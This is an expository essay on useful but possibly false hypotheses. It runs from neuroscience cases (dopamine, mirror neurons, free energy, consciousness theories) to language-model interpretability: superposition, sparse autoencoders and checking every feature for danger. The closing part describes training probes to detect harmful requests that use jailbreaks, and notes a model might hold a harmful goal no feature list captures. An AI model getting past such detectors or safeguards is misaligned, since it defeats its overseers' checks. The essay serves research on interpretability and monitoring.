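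The recordings from cats did not establish that single cells represent edges. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* (2016) points out that a cell represents an edge only if other parts of the brain use that cell's firing. They might instead use the pattern of activity across many cells, or the timing of that activity.

The motor cortex provided some of the best evidence for patterns across many cells. In 1986 Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues described cells there that fired most when a monkey reached in one direction but also responded to many other directions. Suppose a cell that prefers direction θᵢ fires at this rate when the monkey reaches in direction θ:

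$$\text{rate} = 20 + 10\cos(\theta - \theta_i)$$

A cell that prefers 90° fires 25 times a second for a reach at 30°, but also for one at 150°, so nobody could tell from this cell alone which reach the monkey made. Four cells that prefer 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° would fire about 28.7, 25, 11.3 and 15 times a second for a reach at 30°. We can draw an arrow for each cell in its preferred direction, as long as the difference between its rate and 20, and reverse the arrow if the rate is below 20. The four arrows add up to one that points at 30°. When Georgopoulos and colleagues did the same kind of sum with many recorded cells, the result pointed close to the direction of the reach.

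*Assessing the Impact of Single-Cell Stimulation on Local Networks* (2019) cites a finding that small groups of cells in a rat's sensory cortex were seven times as good as single cells at identifying which whisker had been touched. It also cites evidence that single cells can sometimes be very precise.

Some researchers doubted that cells in the motor cortex represent properties of a movement at all. According to *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* (2022), these cells were tuned both to high-level properties such as speed and to low-level ones such as muscle force, and the correlations changed over time. In 2012 Mark Churchland and colleagues proposed treating the whole population as a dynamical system, whose present state largely determines its next one. They found that the population's activity rotated similarly during many different reaches.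 Mikhail Lebedev and colleagues replied in 2019 that such rotations appear whenever the cells' activity peaks in a consistent order, so the finding may reveal less about the mechanism than it seemed.

Face cells are the clearest case of a mistaken idea about single cells leading to a better one. Around 1970, Charles Gross and colleagues found cells in monkeys that responded to hands and faces, and others later found patches of cortex full of face cells. In 2017, Le Chang and Doris Tsao showed that each cell's firing rose steadily along one direction in a space of possible faces and barely changed at right angles to it, so two faces that looked quite different could have the same effect on a cell. If a cell detected one particular face, its response would weaken as a picture departed from that face in any way. From the firing of about 200 cells, Chang and Tsao could reconstruct the face the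 monkey was looking at.

Barlow's idea about firing rates also needs revising. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2026) reports that many cells in the macaque visual cortex have a high resting firing rate, which one feature raises and another lowers. A fall in firing can therefore carry information too.

In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues found a cell in a patient's brain that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, and even to her written name. *The Value of Failure in Science*, a 2020 commentary, argues that such "concept cells" are the same as the "grandmother cells" that many neuroscientists had ridiculed, each of which responds to one person or thing. But experimenters can record from only a tiny fraction of a patient's cells and show a limited set of pictures. If only one cell responded to Halle Berry, they would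 almost certainly never have found it. There must be many such cells, and most of them probably respond to other things as well.

Barlow's doctrine was therefore wrong about much of the brain, but it led experimenters to look for the stimulus that each cell responds to most strongly. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity* credits this search with the discovery that cells that respond to similar stimuli form columns in the cortex. Kunihiko Fukushima based his 1980 neocognitron, a forerunner of today's convolutional networks, on Hubel and Wiesel's arrangement of cells. According to Hu and colleagues, neuroscientists gradually broke up the question of how the brain recognises objects into narrower questions about what a population of neurons represents, how it organises and transforms the information, and how other areas read it out. Chang and Tsao could ask their narrower question only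 because other people had spent decades looking for face detectors.

### Dopamine as a prediction error

In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from cells in the midbrains of monkeys that release the chemical dopamine. An unexpected drop of juice made the cells fire a burst. Once a light or sound regularly came before the juice, the cells fired at this cue and no longer at the juice. If the juice then did not come, their firing fell below its usual rate at about the moment the juice was due.

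In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that this pattern matched a quantity in an algorithm that computer scientists had developed for learning from delayed rewards:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(\text{next state}) - V(\text{state})$$

Here V(state) is the reward the learner expects from that state onwards, r is the reward it has just received, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. δ is the reward prediction error, which is positive when things turn out better than expected and negative when they turn out worse. The learner adds a fraction of δ to V(state) to improve its next prediction.

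Suppose a cue comes at unpredictable times, and one unit of juice follows a step later. Let γ be 0.9 and the fraction be one half. At first the learner expects nothing, so the first juice gives an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the value of the cue rises from 0 to 0.5. On the second trial the cue itself gives an error of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, because it is better news than the learner expected. The juice now gives an error of only 0.5. With enough trials the value of the cue reaches 1. (The waiting period before the cue keeps a value of about 0, since a cue is never imminent.)

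| Trial | Error at the cue | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| After many | 0.9 | 0 |
| After many, juice omitted | 0.9 | −1 |

The first, third and fourth rows match what Schultz had recorded. This was mostly a retrodiction, but a strong one, because the algorithm's inventors weren't trying to fit recordings from monkeys.

The theory also ruled out results that would fit a simpler idea, that dopamine cells respond to anything paired with reward. Suppose an animal already knows that a tone predicts juice, and a light now comes on with the tone. Because the animal already expects the juice, there is no error, and it should learn little about the light, however often juice follows it. In 2001 Pascale Waelti and colleagues found that dopamine cells responded much less to a redundant cue than to another cue paired with juice equally often.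 In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested whether the error signal causes learning. They used light to activate dopamine cells in rats just as a fully predicted reward arrived, which created an artificial error. The rats then learned about the redundant cue, which they would normally have ignored.

Later experiments showed that dopamine signals more than errors in predicting reward. On the standard account, which Nasser, Calu and colleagues (2017) explain in *The Dopamine Prediction Error*, the signal transfers the value of the reward to the cue. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) describes three experiments that activated dopamine cells while rats were learning. The rats learned which event followed which cue, even when the event was neutral, but the cues did not become valuable in themselves. In *Striatal dopamine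 signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) found that dopamine release in rats tracked errors in predicting neutral cues as well as errors in predicting reward. These results count against the original theory as stated, but they preserve its central idea that dopamine signals errors in prediction.

Another revision came from artificial intelligence, where researchers had found that reinforcement learning works better when a network learns the whole range of likely rewards instead of only the average. In 2020 Will Dabney, Zeb Kurth-Nelson and colleagues proposed that dopamine cells also learn this range, because some cells react more strongly to good surprises and others to bad ones. Suppose rewards of 1 and 9 are equally common. A cell that reacts equally to both kinds of surprise settles on a prediction of 5. One that reacts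 three times as strongly to good surprises settles on the prediction V where 3 × (9 − V) = V − 1, which is 7. One with the opposite bias settles on 3. A reward of 6 should therefore excite the cells that predict 3 and 5 and suppress the ones that predict 7.

If all cells shared one prediction, as in the original theory, they would all switch from suppression to excitation at the same reward size. In recordings from mice, the cells switched at different sizes, and those that switched at larger rewards also tended to react more strongly to good surprises, as the new version required.

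The most serious rival came in 2022, when Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed that dopamine does not signal prediction errors. In their model, called ANCCR, an animal that receives a reward looks back for events that came before it more often than chance would explain, and dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. One of their tests gave mice drops of sugar water at random times. If dopamine signaled prediction errors, the response should stay high, or shrink as the mice came to expect sugar in that place. ANCCR implies that the response should grow, and it did. A defender of prediction errors could answer that it grew because the mice first had to learn what the signs of a delivery meant.

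Qian and colleagues tested the two accounts by adding extra rewards. In such a test, juice first follows every cue, and then experimenters double the number of rewards by adding some without that cue. The cue now comes before only half of all rewards, whether or not the extra ones have their own cue, so the backward-looking account predicts the same effect in both cases. On the forward-looking account, unannounced extras make waiting worthwhile even without the cue, so the cue adds less, but extras with their own cue leave its value almost intact. The unannounced extras weakened the response to the cue more, which supports the forward-looking account. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) defends ANCCR by suggesting that animals treat different cues for the same reward as partly the same, so a reward with any cue helps to protect the original one. This auxiliary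 assumption can be tested, because the protection should shrink if the second cue is very different, such as a sound instead of a smell.

ANCCR's supporters also have evidence. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) reports that mice learn more from each reward when rewards are further apart, in direct proportion to the gap. A mouse rewarded every ten minutes therefore learns as much in an hour as one rewarded every minute, from a tenth as many rewards. ANCCR can explain this, unlike models that learn a fixed amount per trial. But *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026) notes that in an older theory, rate estimation theory, the speed of learning also depends on relative times, so the result does not support ANCCR alone. The dispute is still unresolved, though each side can work out what the other's theory predicts for a new experiment.

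### Mirror neurons

In 1991 Vittorio Gallese was recording from a monkey's motor areas in Giacomo Rizzolatti's laboratory in Parma. According to Quanta Magazine's *Overexposure Distorted the Science of Mirror Neurons* (2024), he picked up objects to show the monkey, and cells that had fired when the monkey grasped the objects fired again. The group later found that about 17% of the cells they sampled in F5, an area of the premotor cortex, responded both when a monkey performed an action and when it saw the action performed. The cells did not respond to objects alone or to people miming a grasp. To check that the monkeys weren't making slight movements, the researchers recorded from the primary motor cortex and from muscles, and found no response in either.

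These observations have held up, but scientists dispute the interpretation that we understand an action because seeing it activates our own motor plan for it. Researchers soon extended this idea to speech, imitation and empathy, and proposed that "broken mirrors" cause the social difficulties of autistic people. By 2013, more than 300 papers a year had "mirror neuron" in the title.

The theory did rule out some results. If the same cells are used both to perform an action and to understand it, damaging them should impair both abilities. Gregory Hickok, in *Eight Problems for the Mirror Neuron Theory of Action Understanding* (2009), pointed out that disrupting F5 makes monkeys worse at grasping but that nobody had reported any loss of understanding. Rizzolatti and Laila Craighero had argued that the experiment wasn't feasible because the mirror system spans both halves of the brain and part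 of the parietal lobe, other mechanisms can also recognise actions, and damage to the whole system would cause more general problems.

Hickok replied that the second point weakens the theory. If another mechanism can recognise actions, mirror neurons might only receive its results and prepare a suitable response. The Parma group had already explained other F5 cells this way. Those cells fire when a monkey sees an object it could grasp, and the group thought they selected a grip rather than recognising the object.

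People with brain damage provided the missing test. In one study of 37 patients, the ability to use objects correlated at 0.58 with the ability to recognise mimed actions, which fits the theory. But some patients had lost one ability and kept the other, which should not happen if understanding an action depends on being able to produce it. In another study, a patient recognised only 20% of actions but used objects perfectly. The evidence on speech was similar. Nine people with Broca's aphasia, who have great difficulty speaking, understood single words as well as healthy people did on a 236-item test.

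Hickok also cited an experiment by Caroline Catmur and colleagues that retrained the mirror response. Watching someone's index finger move normally makes the muscles of one's own index finger easier to activate. After volunteers practised moving their little finger whenever they saw an index finger move, watching an index finger move had this effect on their little finger instead. They presumably still knew which finger they were watching, so the response had changed without a change in their understanding.

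The theory's defenders have several replies:

- *Learning to understand others' actions* (2010) argues that mirror neurons could get their properties from learned associations and still help us to understand actions afterwards.
- Critics say that the same movement can serve many intentions, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites evidence that the way a hand moves does carry information about what its owner intends to do next.
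- Hickok had doubted that anyone had shown mirror neurons to exist in humans. In 2010 Roy Mukamel and colleagues recorded cells in surgical patients that responded both to performing and to seeing grasps and facial expressions.

None of these replies explains the patients who can recognise actions that they can't perform. Mirror areas could still have a smaller role, and Heyes and Catmur (2022) conclude in *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?* that they do. These areas help people tell one kind of grip from another and copy how a body moves, but don't seem to help them work out what someone intends. The motor system also helps people distinguish speech sounds in noise, though it is unclear whether mirror neurons in particular are responsible.

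The claim about autism held up worst. In *Continuing to look in the mirror* (2020), Yates and Hobson found insufficient support for the broken mirror hypothesis, though they thought the evidence favoured a combination of two related models. The hypothesis had already led to therapies that taught autistic children to imitate others, and *Anti-ableism and scientific accuracy in autism research* (2023) says these therapies have limited support.

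The debate over mirror neurons lasted so long partly because the meaning of its central term kept changing. Catmur (2014), in *Unconvincing support for role of mirror neurons in "action understanding"*, notes that researchers had used "action understanding" to mean perceiving an action, identifying its goal, or inferring an intention in context. Defenders could therefore answer evidence against one meaning by switching to another. The term "mirror neuron" has also broadened. In 2023 a group at Stanford described cells in mice that fired both when a mouse fought and when it watched a fight. Hickok objects that mirror neurons were by definition motor cells, and that the looser use has made the theory untestable. *Mirror neurons 30 years later* (2022) treats the variety as a discovery, a "mirror mechanism" spread across motor, sensory and emotional areas.

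The backlash also did harm. By 2020 the yearly number of papers on mirror neurons had fallen below 150, and Gallese told Quanta Magazine that researchers avoided the term for fear of rejection. Both the enthusiasm and the backlash drew attention away from what these cells do in monkeys, which Hickok himself thought well worth studying.

### The free energy principle

Karl Friston's free energy principle is much broader than any theory about a type of cell. It starts from a quantity used in statistics. Write o for what the senses receive, s for its hidden causes, p for the brain's model of how the two are related, and q for the brain's current estimate of the causes. The free energy is then

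$$F = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(s)\,\|\,p(s \mid o)\big] - \log p(o)$$

The first term measures how far the estimate is from the one Bayes' rule would give, and it is never negative. The second term, −log p(o), is called surprise, and it is large when the input is improbable under the model.

Suppose someone hears a noise in the garden and at first thinks a cat and a dog are equally likely causes. A cat would make this noise with probability 0.8 and a dog with probability 0.2, so the noise had an overall probability of 0.5 and its surprise is 0.69. F is 0.92 if the listener sticks with even odds, and falls to 0.69 if the listener moves to 80% for the cat, as Bayes' rule requires. Perception can't reduce F further, but an animal can also act to get input it finds less surprising.

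Friston claims that anything that keeps itself in existence while exchanging influences with its surroundings, from a cell to a person, behaves as if it were minimising free energy. In a 2018 interview he compared this to the principle of stationary action in physics and said that no experiment could disprove it; one can only ask whether a particular system conforms to it.

The best-known objection is that an animal trying to avoid surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Friston and colleagues answered in 2012 that animals like us expect to eat, move and meet others, so an empty dark room would soon become very surprising. The answer is fair, but it also shows why the principle rules out so little. Whatever an animal does, we can say it had expectations that make its behaviour unsurprising, much as an Adlerian could explain both the drowning and the rescue by feelings of inferiority.

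Defenders such as the philosopher Mel Andrews reply that the principle is a way of building models, so critics should judge it by the models people build with it, not by whether experiments can refute it. Experiments can't refute calculus either, and physicists rely on it. This defense is reasonable as long as nobody also presents the principle as a discovery about brains.

Mathematicians can still find fault with the derivation. Martin Biehl and colleagues published a technical critique of some of its steps in 2021. In 2022 Miguel Aguilera and colleagues studied simple systems that they could solve exactly, and found that the conditions the derivation needs held only in a narrow range of cases. If brains fall outside that range, the principle may be mathematically valid but not apply to them.

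Unlike the principle itself, the process theories connected with it describe what cells do. The most important is predictive coding, in which higher areas of the brain send predictions down to lower ones, and the lower areas send back only the errors. Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published an influential version in 1999, before Friston proposed his principle. They trained a network of this kind on photographs of natural scenes, and some of its units responded much less to a long bar than to a short one, as some cells in the visual cortex do. Lines in photographs usually continue, so the network's higher level predicted the long bar and left little error to report.

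If predictive coding is right, cells that report errors should not respond more to expected input than to unexpected input, other things being equal. Many experiments have found weaker responses to expected sights and sounds. But cells also respond less when a stimulus repeats, and surprising events attract attention, so either could explain much of the effect. Kevin Walsh and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2020 and found it mixed, even though one of them, the philosopher Andy Clark, was a leading advocate of predictive theories of the mind.

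In 2023 Takuya Isomura, Friston and colleagues tested a more detailed prediction on rat neurons growing in a dish. They stimulated the neurons with random mixtures of two hidden signals, and some neurons came to respond to one signal or the other. They then fitted a model of free energy minimisation to the early recordings and used it to predict, fairly accurately, how the connections would change later. It was a strength of the test that the prediction could have failed, but the researchers could then have concluded that the neurons were using a different model of their input. The success therefore supports this particular account of how neurons learn, but lends almost no support to the free energy principle, which would have been compatible with either result.

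### Consciousness and adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, supporters of rival theories design an experiment together and agree beforehand which results would count against each theory. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the method. The largest such collaboration so far tested two theories of consciousness, whose supporters had for years gathered evidence separately.

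According to Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, a system is conscious to the extent that it affects itself as a whole, in a way that its separate parts don't account for. For anatomical reasons, the theory's supporters expect the brain areas responsible for consciousness to be mainly towards the back. In the global neuronal workspace theory, developed mainly by Stanislas Dehaene, we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely. A sudden burst of activity called ignition starts the broadcast, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays an essential part.

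The two sides first met with neutral researchers in Seattle in March 2018, and the results appeared in *Nature* seven years later, in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025). Participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and watched for a few specified targets. The pictures were always easy to see, so nobody could blame a negative result on weak signals. Of the 256 participants, 120 were scanned with functional MRI and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which measures magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains.

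Neutral teams collected and analysed the data. With the two kinds of scan, they used a third of the participants to settle their methods and kept the rest for the real test. The sides had registered three main predictions:

| Question | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can one read what a person sees? | Best at the back, with nothing added by the front | The prefrontal cortex too | Category in both places; orientation reliably only at the back |
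| How long does the activity last? | As long as the experience | A burst when the picture appears and another when it vanishes | Some lasting activity at the back; no second burst at the front |
| Which areas act in step? | Areas at the back, throughout | Visual areas and the prefrontal cortex, briefly | Neither, on the agreed measure |

The workspace theory failed most clearly in predicting a second burst of prefrontal activity when a picture disappears. A person's experience changes when a picture gives way to a blank screen, so the theory implies that the brain should broadcast that change, just as it does when the picture appears. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of bursts. This was a fairly severe test, because the analysis did find such pairs at ten electrodes in visual areas, and 123 of the prefrontal electrodes responded when the pictures appeared.

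The worst result for integrated information theory was the lack of lasting synchrony between visual areas. Its successes were also weaker than they look in the table. Only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain tracked how long a picture lasted, and no method found a lasting record of which way a face was turned, although people could see this the whole time. The test was lenient because a prediction could pass if it held for just one feature, such as category.

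Both sides kept their theories. Tononi and his colleagues said the results supported their claim that the back of the brain is sufficient for consciousness. They suggested that the experiment might have missed the synchrony because only 12 electrodes were in the relevant early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, or that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies than they had predicted. Too few electrodes is a plausible explanation, but they had agreed to the method in advance. Appealing to lower frequencies gives up part of the prediction, and the low-frequency synchrony that did appear lasted less than 0.75 seconds.

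Defenders of the workspace theory could point out that the prefrontal cortex carried information about category. A second, unplanned measure of connectivity also showed brief links between visual areas and the prefrontal cortex at about the time they had predicted. They can also question whether participants consciously noticed each picture vanish, since the task gave them no reason to, but this reply is weaker because nobody asked the participants.

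The experiment didn't test the core claims of either theory. Nobody can calculate integrated information for a whole brain, so the predictions concerned where and when activity should occur, and supporters can change those details without changing the core claims. Other theories also made several of the same predictions. Many predict that the back of the brain carries visual information, for example, so confirming this is only weak evidence for integrated information theory in particular. In September 2023, after the first results became public, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling that theory pseudoscience, partly because its core remained untested. Others thought the letter was excessive and unfair to a theory whose supporters had just risked a public failure.

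The agreement was useful mainly because it let everyone recognize the excuses. Without it, each side could have published the results that suited it without mentioning the missing burst or the missing synchrony. Few fields can spend seven years on such a project, but supporters of rival theories about language models could do something similar in weeks, because they can all run the same experiments on the same model.

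*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test the two theories again in monkeys and mice, in which researchers can place electrodes much more densely. If lasting synchrony is still missing when the early visual areas are well covered, Tononi and his colleagues will no longer be able to attribute its absence to having only 12 electrodes.

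## How should one judge a hypothesis that is useful but may be false?

Horace Barlow's neuron doctrine was wrong about much of the brain, but neuroscientists learned a great deal by working from it. Researchers who study language models rely on a similar idea, that a network represents features as directions in the space of its activations and uses superposition to fit in more features than the space has dimensions. They don't yet know how much of this idea is true.

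### A weak version, a strong version and an unstated assumption

In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind's interpretability team distinguishes two versions of the claim about directions. The weak version is that some or many of the features a network uses have their own directions, and the strong version is that all or nearly all do. Finding thousands of features with directions confirms the weak version but is poor evidence for the strong one, because researchers who search for directions will miss whatever a network stores in some other way.

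People often also assume, without saying so, that each direction has a single meaning that a person can understand without looking at the rest of the network. Smith calls this assumption monosemanticity. It could be false even if the strong version is true. For example, a network might use one direction to count how many times it has repeated some internal step. The count would match nothing in the input or output and would make sense only to someone who already understood the procedure.

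If the strong version and monosemanticity both hold, a long enough list of features completely describes the model. Some researchers hoped to make such a list and check every feature for danger, a strategy known as enumerative safety.

### Five features in two dimensions

Most neurons in a language model seem to respond to several unrelated things. Superposition would explain this, because features that outnumber the neurons can't have one each. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks really do learn to store features this way. Each input x is a list of numbers, one per feature. The network squeezes the list into fewer dimensions and then tries to restore it:

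$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx + b)$$

Each column of W is the direction for one feature. The entries of WᵀW measure how much the directions overlap, and so how much one feature affects the output for another. The constants b shift the outputs, and ReLU sets negative outputs to zero. Training penalises errors more heavily for features the researchers marked as important.

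With five features and only two dimensions, the result depended on sparsity, the share of the time that a feature is zero:

- When the features were almost always active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three.
- At 80% sparsity it stored four features in two pairs. The members of a pair pointed in opposite directions along the same line.
- At 90% sparsity it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

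A pair of features can share a line because ReLU turns negative values into zero. If one feature has the value 0.8 and the other is zero, the network stores 0.8 on the line, then outputs 0.8 for the first feature and ReLU(−0.8), or zero, for the second. The outputs are wrong when both features are active. If both have the value 0.8, for example, they cancel, and the network outputs zero for each.

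In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.31, while the others have an overlap of −0.81. Suppose every direction has length 1, every active feature has the value 1, and b is −0.31, just enough to remove the leak between neighbours. Numbering the features around the pentagon gives these outputs:

| Active features | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Outputs 4 and 5 |
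|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the network outputs the right feature but at too low a value. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes this shrinking as a consequence of filtering out interference. In the last row, the network misses both active features and outputs one that is inactive. Whether packing is worthwhile therefore depends on how often features are active together. If the five features are independent, two or more are active in 26% of inputs at 80% sparsity, but in only 8% at 90%.

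A space of n dimensions holds only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. However, according to the 2026 review, reading back every combination of active features with a single linear map requires a width that grows almost as fast as the square of the number active at once. For some families of tasks, a layer also needs more width to compute the answers than to store them.

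Elhage and colleagues suggested that real networks may be noisily simulating much larger and sparser ones. They also wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### From superposition to sparse autoencoders

If a model's activations are sums of a few directions from a large set, researchers can try to recover the set. A sparse autoencoder does this for one layer. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text, save the layer's activations a, and train a second network with two steps:

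$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e a + b_e), \qquad \hat{a} = W_d f + b_d$$

The first step turns the activations into a much longer list f, whose entries researchers call latents. The second rebuilds the activations by adding up one direction per latent, in proportion to how active each latent is. Training minimises

$$\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so most latents stay at zero on any given input. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Other designs penalise the number of active latents or keep only the largest few. The method needs no labels, so it can find features that no one thought to look for.

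The superposition hypothesis implied that the latents would be easier to understand than neurons. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic confirmed this in a small one-layer model. The typical neuron scored 0 out of 14 on their interpretability scale, and the latents scored far higher. The following year Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a full-sized commercial model, and found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers held it at a high value, the model's replies turned to the bridge in almost every conversation.

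Smith, who criticizes the strong version of the hypothesis, still called this sequence great science because a theoretical argument had implied that a new method would work, and it did. Steering is better evidence than readable latents, since autoencoders also find readable latents in networks with random weights.

### What didn't fit

In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, as they do the months. Finding the day two days after Monday then means moving two sevenths of the way round. When the researchers changed a model's position on the circle, its answer changed accordingly, so the model was using the circle.

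It is more natural to treat the day of the week as one feature that takes up two dimensions than as seven features in ordinary superposition, sharing two dimensions much as five did in the pentagon. The arithmetic works only if the days are in calendar order, and superposition doesn't explain why unrelated features would be in any particular order.

Elhage and colleagues had anticipated features of this kind, and Chris Olah, who co-wrote their paper, later proposed a broader definition of linear representation. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that the mathematics behind autoencoders can still help to find such features. Engels and colleagues found their circles by grouping related autoencoder latents, so a tool inspired by the simple hypothesis helped to uncover an exception to it. But Olah's broader definition rules out less. Elhage and colleagues point out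 that whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as a feature. Unless someone limits in advance how many dimensions a feature may have, almost any representation could qualify as linear.

One problem with the autoencoders was that in larger dictionaries, one latent often splits into several narrower ones. Smith gives the example of a model that stores three colours and three shapes separately, using six directions. A large dictionary may learn nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape. The training formula favours this. If the six directions are perpendicular and of length 1, representing a red circle with separate colour and shape latents takes two latents at a value of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A single "red circle" latent points between the two directions and needs a value of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The nine-latent dictionary therefore scores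 better, even though the model has six features.

Absorption is a related fault. David Chanin and colleagues showed in 2024 that a latent for words beginning with "s" could fail to activate on a word such as "short" because a latent for that specific word activated instead. Anyone using the general latent as a detector would miss some words that fit its description. A newer design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, has considerably reduced this problem by training small dictionaries nested inside larger ones.

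Dictionaries also differ from run to run. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with 131,000 latents on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values, and found that about 30% of the latents were shared. As Smith argues, the stronger versions of the hypothesis seem to predict a single set of true features that any good enough autoencoder would find. One design passed this test under ideal conditions, on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data with all features equally common. On real models, either the autoencoders fail to find the true set or no single set exists, and the disagreement between runs doesn't show which.

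Finally, autoencoders leave a lot out. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction typically made a language model predict text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. He thought many people outside interpretability research didn't realise this, partly because almost all papers on autoencoders reported the damage as a raw increase in loss. Under the scaling formula of Kaplan and colleagues, a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is like cutting the number of weights by a factor of 44, while an equal rise from 4.5 to 5.0 is like cutting it by a factor of 4. Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, agreed with the general point but replied that the right scaling curve is hard to find, which makes the conversion to compute uncertain.

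### Was superposition the wrong explanation?

Cammarata, one of the people who first proposed the idea, raised a more basic challenge to it in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that he and Olah misread their original example, a circuit in an image classifier described in *Zoom In*. The circuit seemed to spread a car feature across a group of unrelated dog neurons, as if storing it there for later layers to retrieve. He now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. He also retrained the classifier with modern improvements to its design, keeping its size and data the same, and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

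Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, extends the argument to language models. In a preliminary audit of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function if one counts their positive and negative activity separately. He thinks most neurons that seem to mix concepts started with one and extended to related ones during training. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" but is what "diy" stands for.

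A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), argues that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one kind of model raised the loss by only 2.9%.

Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis, and his 90% figure depends on how strictly one defines a single job. Even if he is right about neurons, superposition could still occur in the residual stream. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million MLP neurons, all writing to a stream with 5,120 dimensions. If even a small fraction write distinct features, their directions have to overlap. His hypothesis most threatens the explanation that originally made superposition persuasive, that neurons look confusing because networks represent unrelated features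 in the same neuron. The claim about directions would still hold, since a neuron that stands for one feature is itself a direction.

### The case against a complete catalogue

Smith's main objection to the strong version comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can know something without containing any statement of it. For example, a chess program might rate one move above another because it searched 200 moves ahead and the resulting positions were better on average. One may be able to read that rating from the program's internal state, but the reasons for it are spread over the whole search. Smith calls this tacit representation. A bacterium behaves as if it were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, though nothing inside it represents that goal.

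If a language model pursued a harmful goal in the same way, a complete list of its features might not include the goal. Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model, and uses chess only to show that the gap is possible. His simpler objection is that saying a model recognises Arabic "with an Arabic feature" doesn't explain how it does so. The feature might check for Arabic letters or depend on grammar, and the two methods would fail on different texts.

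Some commenters on the essay agreed with its conclusion but doubted that anyone could test it. One argued that existing methods can't tell whether the strong version is false, or true but with many features that people can't understand. The same commenter had found many concepts hard to steer, and took this as weak evidence that they had no direction. Smith accepted that experiments on directions alone are hard to design, and thought researchers should put more effort into a version that makes strong predictions.

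Elhage and colleagues never claimed that every feature has a direction. They expected linear representation to be widespread, and thought it important not to settle on a definition of "feature" too early. Smith doubted that many researchers would defend the strong version if asked. His concern was with plans that need it to be true. This suggests a good way to judge a hypothesis that may be false, which is to ask how much of it each use depends on:

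| Use | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Detect one concept with a probe | That concept has a usable direction |
| Explore a model for surprises | Many features have directions, and the autoencoder finds some of them |
| Certify a model by checking every feature | All features have understandable directions, and the autoencoder misses none |

A researcher can have good reason to rely on the first row and none to rely on the last.

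### When simple probes won

The second row does not show whether autoencoders are worth using. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind tested them on a practical problem, detecting when a user asks a chatbot for something harmful.

The researchers compared two kinds of detector on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model. The first was an ordinary linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the activations in a layer and learns the weights from labelled examples. The second could use only one or a few latents from an autoencoder. The researchers expected the linear probe to do better on familiar prompts, since it can use everything in the layer. They thought the second detector might do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a few meaningful latents should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

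The training set had 4,046 prompts. Some were harmful requests that used jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. Others only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The researchers then tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with new jailbreaks and new ways of making harmless requests look harmful.

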